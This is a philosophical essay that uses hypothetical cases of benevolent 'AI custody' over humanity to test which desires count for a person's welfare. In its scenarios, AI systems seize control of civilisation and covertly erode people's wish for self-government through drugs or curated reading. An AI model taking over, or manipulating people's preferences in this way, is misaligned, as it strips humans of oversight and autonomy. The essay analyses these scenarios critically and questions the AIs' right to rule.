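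But a harm seems to need a victim, and Mara will be dead by the time custody comes. Defenders of posthumous harm therefore have to say when she suffers it, a difficulty that goes back to Epicurus. Some accept that the harm occurs after her death, when there is nobody to undergo it. Nagel doubts that every misfortune has a date, and points out that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, though it is hard to say when that was true.

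Pitcher and Feinberg placed the harm in the person's lifetime. Pitcher argued that this doesn't require the future to change the past, using an example from 1983 that Franchitti quotes in *I Owe It to Her*. If the world were blown to pieces under Ronald Reagan's successor, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. In the same way, custody could make it true of Mara at forty that her wish would fail. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* describes a similar view, on which a Mrs White, whose business fails after she dies, was harmed from the moment she acquired an interest in its survival.

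Heathwood thinks this involves no objectionable backward causation, and he seems to be right. Still, it is easier to accept that a later event can make Reagan the second-to-last president than that it can make his life go worse. On this view, later custody makes Mara's life worse by 12, and this loss is spread over years when she was happy, humans governed and she had no reason to complain.

Forrester avoids this result by adopting concurrentism, the view that a person benefits from a thing only while she both wants it and has it. He argues that how much something benefits you at a given time should match how much you want it then, and the dead want nothing. For example, a man might want quiet while his neighbours are noisy, and company once they have moved away. He gets both, but neither when he wants it, so he doesn't benefit.

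Forrester thinks concurrentism has the advantage of ruling out posthumous harm, but whether it does depends on how we describe what Mara wants. "Humans govern" can be true one year and false the next, whereas "Humans govern in the year 2200", if false, is false throughout her life. Forrester accepts that for wishes about a fixed date, his view agrees with the view that people benefit at the time they have the desire. By the same reasoning, such a wish could fail while Mara still has it. In a footnote to an earlier draft of *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester allowed that events after someone's death might harm her during her life. The awareness requirement, if extended to harms, would fully rule out this harm to Mara, because she could never have known what happened in 2200.

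Brandt gives a simpler reason for siding with concurrentism. His six-year-old son once decided to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If the son no longer cares about this when he turns fifty, not riding does him no harm. And if a wish stops mattering once the person no longer has it, the wishes of the dead seem to stop mattering too.

One reply is that the boy presumably wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty. Mara, by contrast, wanted humans to govern in the next century whether or not she was still there to want it. Heathwood answers that even if the boy had insisted on the ride whatever his older self thought, it would still be hard to believe that missing it harmed him.

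*Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024) offers the better reply that a dead person, unlike the boy, has not changed their mind. In Asker's example, Andy wants a certain poem read on his eightieth birthday, decides after careful thought that he wants a different one, and then, before the birthday, has a stroke that leaves him unable to care about poetry. His family should still read the second poem, and the best explanation may be that his welfare still depends on the wish he lost through the stroke but not on the one he gave up. Mara died wanting humans to govern, so her wish is like the one Andy lost through the stroke.

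### A wish that wears off

Now suppose that Mara lives through the change and minds it for ten years, but then gradually stops caring who decides about the oceans. Her friends and violins are as good as ever.

On a theory that counts only present desires, her score rises from 8 to 17 when she stops wanting humans to stay in charge. She is still worse off than she might have been, because she would have scored 26 if humans had stayed in charge and she had gone on caring. But she no longer has a frustrated wish, and the remaining loss of 9 is a satisfaction she might have had.

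If past desires count too, it matters that the younger Mara wanted humans to govern in these later years whether or not she still cared. Asker discusses David Boonin's proposal that something can make a person's whole life go worse without making the rest of it go worse. On his view, custody in Mara's old age still harms her life as a whole because it frustrates a wish she once had, but it doesn't make her remaining years worse. Asker thinks even this goes too far if Mara has really changed her mind. Similarly, if someone releases you from a promise to exhibit her paintings, you no longer owe her even part of the exhibition.

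It is hard to say whether Mara has changed her mind. Asker counts a change that happens through a subconscious process, so if her wish fades because she is comfortable, she has probably abandoned it. If the AI systems remove it with a drug, she hasn't changed her mind, just as Andy didn't when he had his stroke, and her old wish still counts. But the AI systems might instead choose what she reads and whom she meets, so that she eventually stops caring for reasons that seem to her to be her own. Asker admits that most changes of desire are to some extent involuntary, and this one might or might not count as a change of mind.

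Secretly removing the wish would harm Mara in another way. She wants to run her own affairs, and most people would count their own minds as part of their affairs. If the drug frustrates that desire, she scores 8 − 4 + 5 = 9, only one point more than the 8 she had while she minded custody.

Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, objects to weighing a desire only by its strength at the moment it is satisfied or frustrated. A driver's sudden urge to shout at another motorist may be stronger at that moment than a steady wish to finish a book, but it hardly matters more to his life. Mariqueo-Russell proposes that a desire's weight should depend on its average strength over the whole time a person has it, and should increase with that time, though each further year adds less than the one before.

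Suppose Mara's wish has a strength of 9 for thirty years and then 3 for ten. Its average is 7.5, so on this theory it weighs more than twice as much in her last years as its present strength suggests, even before we add anything for the forty years she has held it. That seems a fair way to treat a conviction that has weakened with age. The theory is less helpful if the wish disappears altogether, because Mariqueo-Russell leaves open whether lost desires count. If they do, the AI systems would, oddly, do Mara less harm by wearing her wish down over ten years than by erasing it in a moment, because the slow decline would lower its average while the sudden erasure would leave it at 9.

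An example from Nagel suggests that a person can lose a great deal by ceasing to want it. A brain injury leaves an intelligent man with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies the few desires he has left. Most people think this is a terrible misfortune for him, although he doesn't mind it. Nagel explains the misfortune by comparing what the man is with what he was and could have been. Mara has kept her intelligence and lost one wish, so the comparison can't show that she has suffered anything as bad. It does suggest that her contentment doesn't rule out harm. But Nagel's explanation appeals to the man's lost possibilities as well as his lost hopes, so anyone who applies it to Mara is no longer relying only on what she wants.

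### Wanting only what is available

Mara's fading wish may be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, a desire that has shrunk to fit what a person can get. The standard example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, and Elster saw that as a reason to distrust it. He also distinguished it from learning. If someone wants a thing again as soon as she can have it, she had probably only adapted, whereas someone who has learned that she doesn't like it still won't want it.

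To apply that test, we would have to offer humans control again and see whether Mara's wish returned. Permanent custody makes that impossible, so nobody may ever know whether she has come to see that self-government was overrated or has only adjusted to losing it.

Amartya Sen argued against measuring welfare by desires at all, because desires adapt to circumstances. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) he noted that people who have been poor or dominated for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to hope for little, so a measure based on their desires makes their deprivation look slight. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it.

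These examples are convincing because we already know that hunger and dirty water are bad for people. Mara is well fed, and the dispute is over whether living without human government is bad for her. We would need an independent reason to think she is deprived before we could say that her new contentment hides a deprivation.

Not all adaptation is suspect, either. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has adapted to what she can still do, and it would be perverse to insist that her life is going badly because she once wanted to perform. In the worst cases, the wrong seems to be that somebody else has narrowed a person's options and benefits from her not minding. That would be a serious complaint against Mara's custodians if they had encouraged her to forget, but it would concern how they treated her, and it could be justified even if her life were going no worse.

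### Someone who never wanted it

Ines was born forty years after custody began. She likes her work and her friends. She wants humanity to survive, but she has no more desire for humans to govern civilisation than most people today have to govern the weather. If her other desires are the same as Mara's and equally strong, she scores 17.

Ines has no wish for human control, so on a theory of actual desires, its loss frustrates nothing. Growing up under human control might have given her that wish and satisfied it, raising her score by 9 to 26, but Parfit's example of harmless daily injections makes it doubtful that giving someone a new desire and then satisfying it benefits them. Ines also probably wouldn't have existed under human control, because forty years of different decisions would have led different people to meet and have children at different times.

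On an informed-desire theory, Ines is missing something important without knowing it if she would want human control once she vividly understood what it had been. This is most plausible if the AI systems have kept the subject out of her schoolbooks. Her indifference would then be weak evidence about what is good for her, like a child's indifference to fruit she has never tasted. But the theory has the same problem in Ines's case as in that of Mara's indifferent neighbour, since giving humans control tomorrow would do nothing for her as she is now.

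Nagel remarked that blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and would be none for a man if all humans were naturally blind. Likewise, custody may be no misfortune for Ines's generation if it is the only condition they could have known. Nagel was not satisfied with this reasoning. He argued that if everyone were certain to die after six months of agony, the agony would be no less bad for being inevitable, and he asked why a deprivation should be different. One possible answer is that agony is bad for anyone who feels it, while a desire theorist can call an absence a deprivation only if the person wants what is missing, or would want it if informed.

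Suppose Ines has read every history there is, understands what people once felt about governing themselves, and is still not interested. No desire theory implies that the absence of human control is bad for her in itself. Within about a century of the change, everyone who had known human government would be dead. If all their descendants were like Ines, custody would by then no longer harm any living person in this way, although custody itself would not have changed.

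## How far does the judgment of life under AI custody depend on which desires count?

Mara and Ines live equally comfortably under custody, but a desire theory may imply that Mara is greatly harmed and Ines is not harmed at all. Different desire theories also imply different conclusions about Mara. Comparing five people who are as healthy, comfortable and free as Mara, but who differ in what they want or know, shows how much depends on the choice of theory.

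Mara wants human control with a strength of 9. Suppose that a month of reading history would not change this wish, and that 2 of the 9 units are for her own sake. The campaigner wants human control just as strongly, but after thirty years of work, 6 of her 9 units are for her own sake. In the third case, Mara lives under concealed custody and wrongly believes that humans govern. She also wants to know who governs, with a strength of 3. Ines grew up under custody and has no wish about who is in control. Felix, a retired baker, wants AI systems to be in charge as strongly as Mara wants humans to be. He finds it beautiful that something wiser than any of us should run civilisation. He wants this for nobody's sake and has never done anything to bring it about.

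Each entry in the table is the number of points the person loses under custody, compared with a world where humans govern and the person's desires are the same. The entries leave out distress. The row for aims counts only central aims, as Griffin suggests, and the row for awareness applies the awareness requirement to harms as well as benefits.

| Which desires count | Mara | The campaigner | Mara, deceived | Ines | Felix |
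|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (unrestricted) | 18: her wish counts in full | 18: her wish is as strong as Mara's | 24: she also fails to learn who governs | 0: she has no such wish | Gains 18: he gets what he wants |
| Informed desires | 18: history leaves her wish as it was | 18: she already knew the history | 24: she would still want both things | 18 if history would give her Mara's wish, otherwise 0 | Gains 18, if his wish survives the history |
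| Overvold's rule | 0: humans could govern without her | 0: they could govern without her too | 6: she can't know anything unless she exists | 0: she has no such wish | 0: AI systems could govern without him |
| Own-sake desires | 4: only 2 units are for her own sake | 12: 6 units are for her own sake | 10: the same 2 units, and her wish to know | 0: she has no such wish | 0: he wants it for nobody's sake |
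| Central aims | 0: she only hoped | 18: she built her life around it | 0: neither wish is an aim of hers | 0: she has no such aim | 0: he only hoped |
| Desires she is aware of satisfying or not | 18: she knows who governs | 18: she knows how it ended | 12: she misses two benefits but notices no frustration | 0: she has no such wish | Gains 18: he knows who governs |

Mara loses 18 points if every desire counts and none under Overvold's rule, although the two theories agree about everything that happens to her.

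The theories differ even on whether being deceived is worse for Mara. Concealed custody lowers her score by 6 points more than open custody does on the unrestricted theory, and by 6 points less if harms require awareness. Under Overvold's rule, the deception is the only thing in the table that harms anyone.

Only the rows for own-sake desires and central aims distinguish Mara from the campaigner. This counts in their favour if the campaigner really has more at stake, but the table leaves out the campaigner's wish to win in her lifetime by her own efforts, which human control that survived by luck would also frustrate. If we instead compare custody with a world in which her treaty worked, and the wish has a strength of 7, she loses a further 14, even under Overvold's rule.

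Felix's case is awkward for anyone who hoped that the unrestricted theory would show what is bad about custody, because the theory implies that custody benefits him as much as it harms Mara. The theory also faces what Yu calls the problem of prudential neutrality. It apparently implies that satisfying a desire you have is as good for you as replacing it with an equally strong one and satisfying that instead. For example, if a drug made Mara want AI custody as strongly as she now wants human control, taking it and living under custody would apparently be as good for her as keeping human control.

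We can accept more than one of these restrictions. Barrett leaves open whether a person must be aware that she has what she wants, so that people who disagree about awareness can still accept his theory. If we count only own-sake desires and also require awareness, the deceived Mara loses 5 points instead of 10 or 12.

### Is a frustrated wish bad, or only a missed benefit?

Most of these figures depend on giving Mara −9 for a frustrated wish that would have earned her +9 if fulfilled. Kagan doubts this kind of scoring in *An Introduction to Ill-Being* (2014). He argues that someone who doesn't get what she wants misses an improvement in her life, but that this alone isn't positively bad for her, just as missing a pleasure is worse than having it but isn't a pain. If Mara's frustrated wish scores 0 instead, her total under custody is 17 and her loss is 9.

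Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, replies by comparing two people on a cloudy day. One doesn't care about the weather and the other wants sunshine. The first person's situation is neutral, and the second person seems worse off. If she is, her situation must contain something bad in itself, because merely lacking a benefit would have left her at neutral too.

Mara and Ines, who both live under custody, can be compared in the same way as the person who wants sunshine and the person who doesn't care about it. If Mara's frustrated wish is bad in itself, she scores 8 and Ines scores 17. If it is only a missed benefit, they both score 17. It is much less obvious here than in the sunshine case that the person with the frustrated wish is worse off. This may be because we imagine the person who wants sunshine looking up at the clouds and minding them, whereas Mara is thinking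 about varnish rather than her frustrated wish.

Heathwood tentatively concludes that what is bad for us is getting something we are averse to, not failing to get something we want. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a creature too simple to think about anything that isn't happening. It can dislike a taste while tasting it, but it can't want the taste to be absent, because it can't conceive of the absence.

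People can also want a thing without being averse to its absence. In another of Heathwood's examples, a train passenger hears a rumour of free beer. He would love one, but isn't disappointed when none comes. At first he still seems worse off than a passenger who had no interest in beer. Heathwood counters with the example of a label in his shirt that he dislikes feeling. When he can't feel it, he is no better off than someone who wouldn't have minded it. If escaping what we dislike is no benefit in itself, perhaps missing what we like is no harm in itself.

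Pallies (2022), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, reaches a similar view by comparing two of his own desires. He would hate to be covered in ants, but takes it for granted that he isn't and gets no pleasure from it. He would love to be on television, but doesn't mind that he probably never will be. Being covered in ants would leave him much worse off than it would leave someone who didn't care about ants. But on a day without ants, he is hardly better off than that person. If he were, we could improve our lives by learning to dread things that were never going to happen.

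Pallies concludes that getting what attracts us is good for us and getting what we are averse to is bad for us, in proportion to how strong the attraction or aversion is. He treats a desire's strength as roughly the sum of the two, so we can divide Mara's 9 units between attraction to human control and aversion to rule by AI systems. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table treats her other desires purely as attractions.

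| How we score Mara's wish | Under AI custody | Under human control | Loss from custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction is good and frustration is bad | 8 | 26 | 18 |
| Frustration is only a missed benefit | 17 | 26 | 9 |
| Attraction 9, aversion 0 | 17 | 26 | 9 |
| Attraction 3, aversion 6 | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Attraction 0, aversion 9 | 8 | 17 | 9 |

On Pallies's view, Mara loses 9 however we divide her wish, but the division determines what kind of loss it is. If she is only attracted to human control, custody deprives her of something good and leaves her no worse off than Ines. If she is only averse to rule by AI, custody does her positive harm, but human control never benefited her. Many people today may be closer to the second case, since they take human control for granted and give it little thought until someone describes losing it.

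Heathwood thinks that counting both the frustrated desire and the unwelcome result as bad counts the same misfortune twice, because the two states are so closely related. If Mara were attracted to human control with a strength of 9 and also averse to AI rule with a strength of 9, counting both would give her −18 for custody and a total of −1.

Frustrations might also matter more than satisfactions. Pallies points out that a pessimist could accept the ordinary desire theory and still hold that a frustration is five times as bad as an equally strong satisfaction is good. Mara's total under custody would then be 17 − 45 = −28. Even a multiplier of 2 would make it negative, so anyone who says that her life under custody is good or bad on balance relies on a view about how to weigh frustrations.

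(The difference between attraction and aversion disappears if a desire is just a disposition to choose, as many economists think. Being disposed to end AI rule and being disposed to bring about its absence are the same disposition. Heathwood accepts this, and on that conception the loss is 18 again. He thinks it is the wrong conception for a theory of welfare.)

### Would extinction be worse for Mara?

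Let x be the strength of Mara's wish for human control. With the original scoring, her other wishes add up to 17 under custody, so her total is 17 − x. If x is 20, her total is −3.

Whether Mara would then be better off dead depends on whether her desires still count after she dies. If a desire counts only while she has it, as Forrester holds, she scores zero for any time after her death. If her wish has a strength of 20, each further period of comfortable life under custody would lower her total, so she would be better off dead. That is very hard to accept about someone who looks forward to the day on most mornings.

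The result changes if desires count after death, as they do on Lukas's theory. Suppose that the alternative to custody is human extinction, and that Mara dies with everyone else. Her wish for humanity to survive now fails, which gives her −5. Her wish for human control fails too, because, as Bales remarks, people who don't exist typically have no influence. That gives her −x. Her wishes for comfort and for running her own affairs are presumably conditional on being alive, so they add nothing. The difference between custody and extinction is

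(17 − x) − (−5 − x) = 22.

The strength of her wish cancels out. However much she hates custody, extinction is worse for her by 22 points, because it frustrates the same wish and takes away everything else. (If she wanted her private comforts unconditionally, extinction would frustrate those wishes as well, and the difference would be 34.)

But counting desires after death also has an odd result. If Mara secured human control for good by giving up her life, humanity would survive and govern itself, so she would score 5 + x.

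| When desires count | Mara lives under custody | Everyone dies | Mara dies and humans keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only while she has them | 17 − x (8 if x is 9) | 0 | 0 |
| After her death too | 17 − x (8 if x is 9) | −5 − x (−14 if x is 9) | 5 + x (14 if x is 9) |

If Mara's wish has its usual strength of 9, the theory implies that dying for human control would be better for her than living under custody, by 14 to 8. It implies the same whenever the strength of her wish, x, is above 6. She might well choose to die for the cause, but it is hard to believe that dying would be better for her.

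If a frustrated wish counts only as a missed benefit, both odd results disappear at this strength. Living under custody then scores 17, dying for human control 14, and extinction 0. Custody can never be worse for her than extinction on this scoring, because custody gives her some of what she wants and extinction gives her none.

Restricting the desires that count also makes it harder to conclude that Mara would be better off dead. Overvold's rule gives her a score of 12 under custody, however strong her wish is. Barrett's theory subtracts from that 12 whatever part of the wish is for her own sake, so her total is negative only if that part exceeds 12. Barrett leaves open whether satisfying a desire after someone's death can benefit them, though he is inclined to think it can't.

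### What custody could cost on any of these theories

Some harms don't depend on which desires count. If custody makes Mara miserable, that is bad for her on every or nearly every row of the first table. She wants the misery to stop, for her own sake. She can't help being aware of it, and it interferes with her aims, whatever they are. The same is true of losing control over her own life.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook 2025) imagines a future in which people have lost that control too. An AI that acts in humanity's best interests places the whole species under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them well. It tells people what to eat, whom to date and what work to do, and because its judgment is better than theirs, disobeying seems irrational. If this happened to Mara, her wish to run her daily affairs would add −4 to her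 total instead of 4. The total would fall from 8 to 0 on the unrestricted theory, and from 12 to 4 under Overvold's rule.

Krook thinks nothing could make up for such a loss. He cites American slave owners' claim that their slaves were happy, and the reply of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's reply refutes the slave owners by showing that the slaves were suffering, which any theory can count as a harm. But it gives no reason to think that a loss of freedom harms someone who really is content.

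A desire theory can't easily support Krook's claim that nothing would compensate for lost autonomy, because it weighs every desire by its strength and most people want other things too. Krook complains that people are too eager to trade liberty for convenience. If they are, and they understand the trade, a desire theory implies that some of them gain by it. His claim makes better sense as the view that autonomy is good for people whether or not they want it.

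Research on people without ordinary jobs offers a good deal of evidence about losing, or giving up, one important kind of personal choice. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, reviewed this research to see how humans might fare if AI took over most work. They found that how people fare depends greatly on whether they chose not to work. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retired people feel that they were forced to retire. Those who retired voluntarily report better physical and mental health than those who did not, even after researchers allow for differences in earlier health, income, type of job and life events.

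A study of mothers in the same review similarly found that how well a mother was doing depended mostly on whether her situation matched her wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were doing worse than any other group, including those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home. A desire theory would predict this about a woman's own working life.

But these studies measure things like life satisfaction, depression and physical health. They show that people tend to feel worse and become ill when they can't live as they want, though they can't show whether a frustrated desire is bad for someone who feels fine. They also concern people's choices about their own work, so they provide little evidence about a wish for humanity to govern itself.

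Some findings suggest that custody might distress people less than we would expect. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and counted as retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A British study found that unemployment was easier to bear for people whose partners or neighbours were also out of work. Much of the pain of unemployment seems to come from falling short of what others expect. People under custody would not fall short in this way by not governing, because no human would govern.

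Other findings are less reassuring, because people who depend on someone else's support are vulnerable if it stops. Chan and colleagues report that when couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, partly because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children. In the Gulf states, secure government jobs were associated with high well-being. But after oil prices fell and governments cut subsidies on necessities, people protested, and the authorities often responded with repression.

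Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all this evidence comes from modern, largely post-industrial societies, where people learn early that they ought to work. People raised without that expectation might not mind not having a job. Chan and colleagues also used their own judgment to choose which studies to include, and they left out trials of universal basic income. The review gives good reason to expect that forcing people out of work would harm many of them in the near future, but it is a weaker guide to Ines's generation.

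Dependence would matter even to someone with no wish about who governs. Bales points out that humanity has some protection against extinction because the people who now make many decisions want it to survive. Custody removes that protection unless the AI systems also want humanity to survive. If the systems had a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, Mara's expected score under Overvold's rule would fall from 12 to 9.

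### Adding up eight billion wishes

If everyone on Earth were like Mara, the unrestricted theory would put humanity's total loss from custody at 144 billion points, or 18 for each of eight billion people. Adding up the effects of one event on many people is not wrong in general. When a river floods a thousand houses, each household loses something, and those losses can be added. It is less clear that custody causes each person a loss of her own, and if it doesn't, the total counts the same loss eight billion times.

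The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a more precise objection in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person will have or enjoy herself, from external preferences, which are about what other people will have. Suppose a town must choose between building a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences too, each swimmer benefits from other people's wish that she swim as well as from her own. Dworkin called this a form of double counting and thought it undermined utilitarians' claim to treat everyone as equals.

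The part of Mara's wish that is for her grandchildren's sake fits this description well. Suppose custody leaves each of three grandchildren 10 points worse off, for a total loss of 30. If 3 units of Mara's wish are for their sake, the unrestricted theory adds another 6 to her own loss. Harm to the grandchildren then counts for more than equal harm to an orphan, because they have a grandmother who cares about them.

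The economist John Harsanyi, who based his utilitarianism on people's preferences, came to a similar conclusion in stages. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he left out only antisocial preferences, such as those arising from envy or sadism. He later proposed leaving out all external preferences, including kind ones, partly because counting them would favour people with many well-wishers.

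The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed with Dworkin. He argued that the swimmer and her admirer are two people with one preference each, and the town counts each preference once. Ignoring the admirer's preference would leave him out. Hart seems right about the counting, but this doesn't remove the unfairness to the orphan.

The part of Mara's wish that is for nobody's sake can be counted without counting anything twice, because no one else's welfare already includes it. But counting it turns the measurement of welfare into something like a referendum. If three billion people shared Mara's wish and five billion shared Felix's, the unrestricted theory would imply that custody made humanity better off by 36 billion points, before we had considered whether anyone was warm, fed or free. A government might reasonably decide such a question by voting, but it would be strange to call the result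 a discovery about how well people's lives were going.

Custody may still harm Mara. Dworkin and Harsanyi asked which preferences should be added together, in government or in moral theory, when comparing outcomes for everybody. Her wish could matter to her own welfare even if it would be unfair to let it count against other people's.

### Wrong, or bad for the world, without harming Mara

Someone who accepts Overvold's row of the table can still strongly oppose custody. Lukas notes that, on the unrestricted theory, a man who enslaved everyone on Earth for his own benefit might have a life that was very good for him and a disaster for the world. Custody could be the reverse of this.

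One objection is that the AI systems may have no right to their power. Bales stays mostly neutral about what makes power over others illegitimate, but he thinks it plausibly matters whether those in power could act against people's interests, or without having to respond to them. The custodians are kind, but nothing makes them answer to Mara or Ines. Even Ines could complain that they have no right to rule her, without claiming that their rule makes her life worse.

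Custody might also be bad because it gives later generations worse lives, even if it is worse for no one. Suppose that if humans had kept control, people in Ines's time would have wanted human government, had it, and scored 26. Under custody, Ines and her contemporaries score 17. But they are probably not the same people who would have lived under human control, so Ines can't say she would have scored 26. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Many philosophers respond that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, and here it would be worse by 9 points per person.

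Human self-government may also be valuable in itself, as some people think a wild river or a great painting is. Mara may think so, and she may be right. Her wish would then be a response to something worth preserving, and losing self-government would be just as bad if everyone stopped minding. Some people who worry about humanity's future would disagree. Bales quotes a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which an existential risk threatens to destroy the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life" for desirable development. AI systems that humans built might count as such life. If they went on to build a splendid civilisation, custody might not be an existential catastrophe by that definition, even though humans had no part in running it.

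These objections require different remedies from a complaint about Mara's welfare. If her frustrated wish were the only problem with custody, the AI systems could solve it by persuading her to want what Felix wants. But persuading her would not give them a right to rule, and if human self-government is valuable in itself, the world would still lack it.
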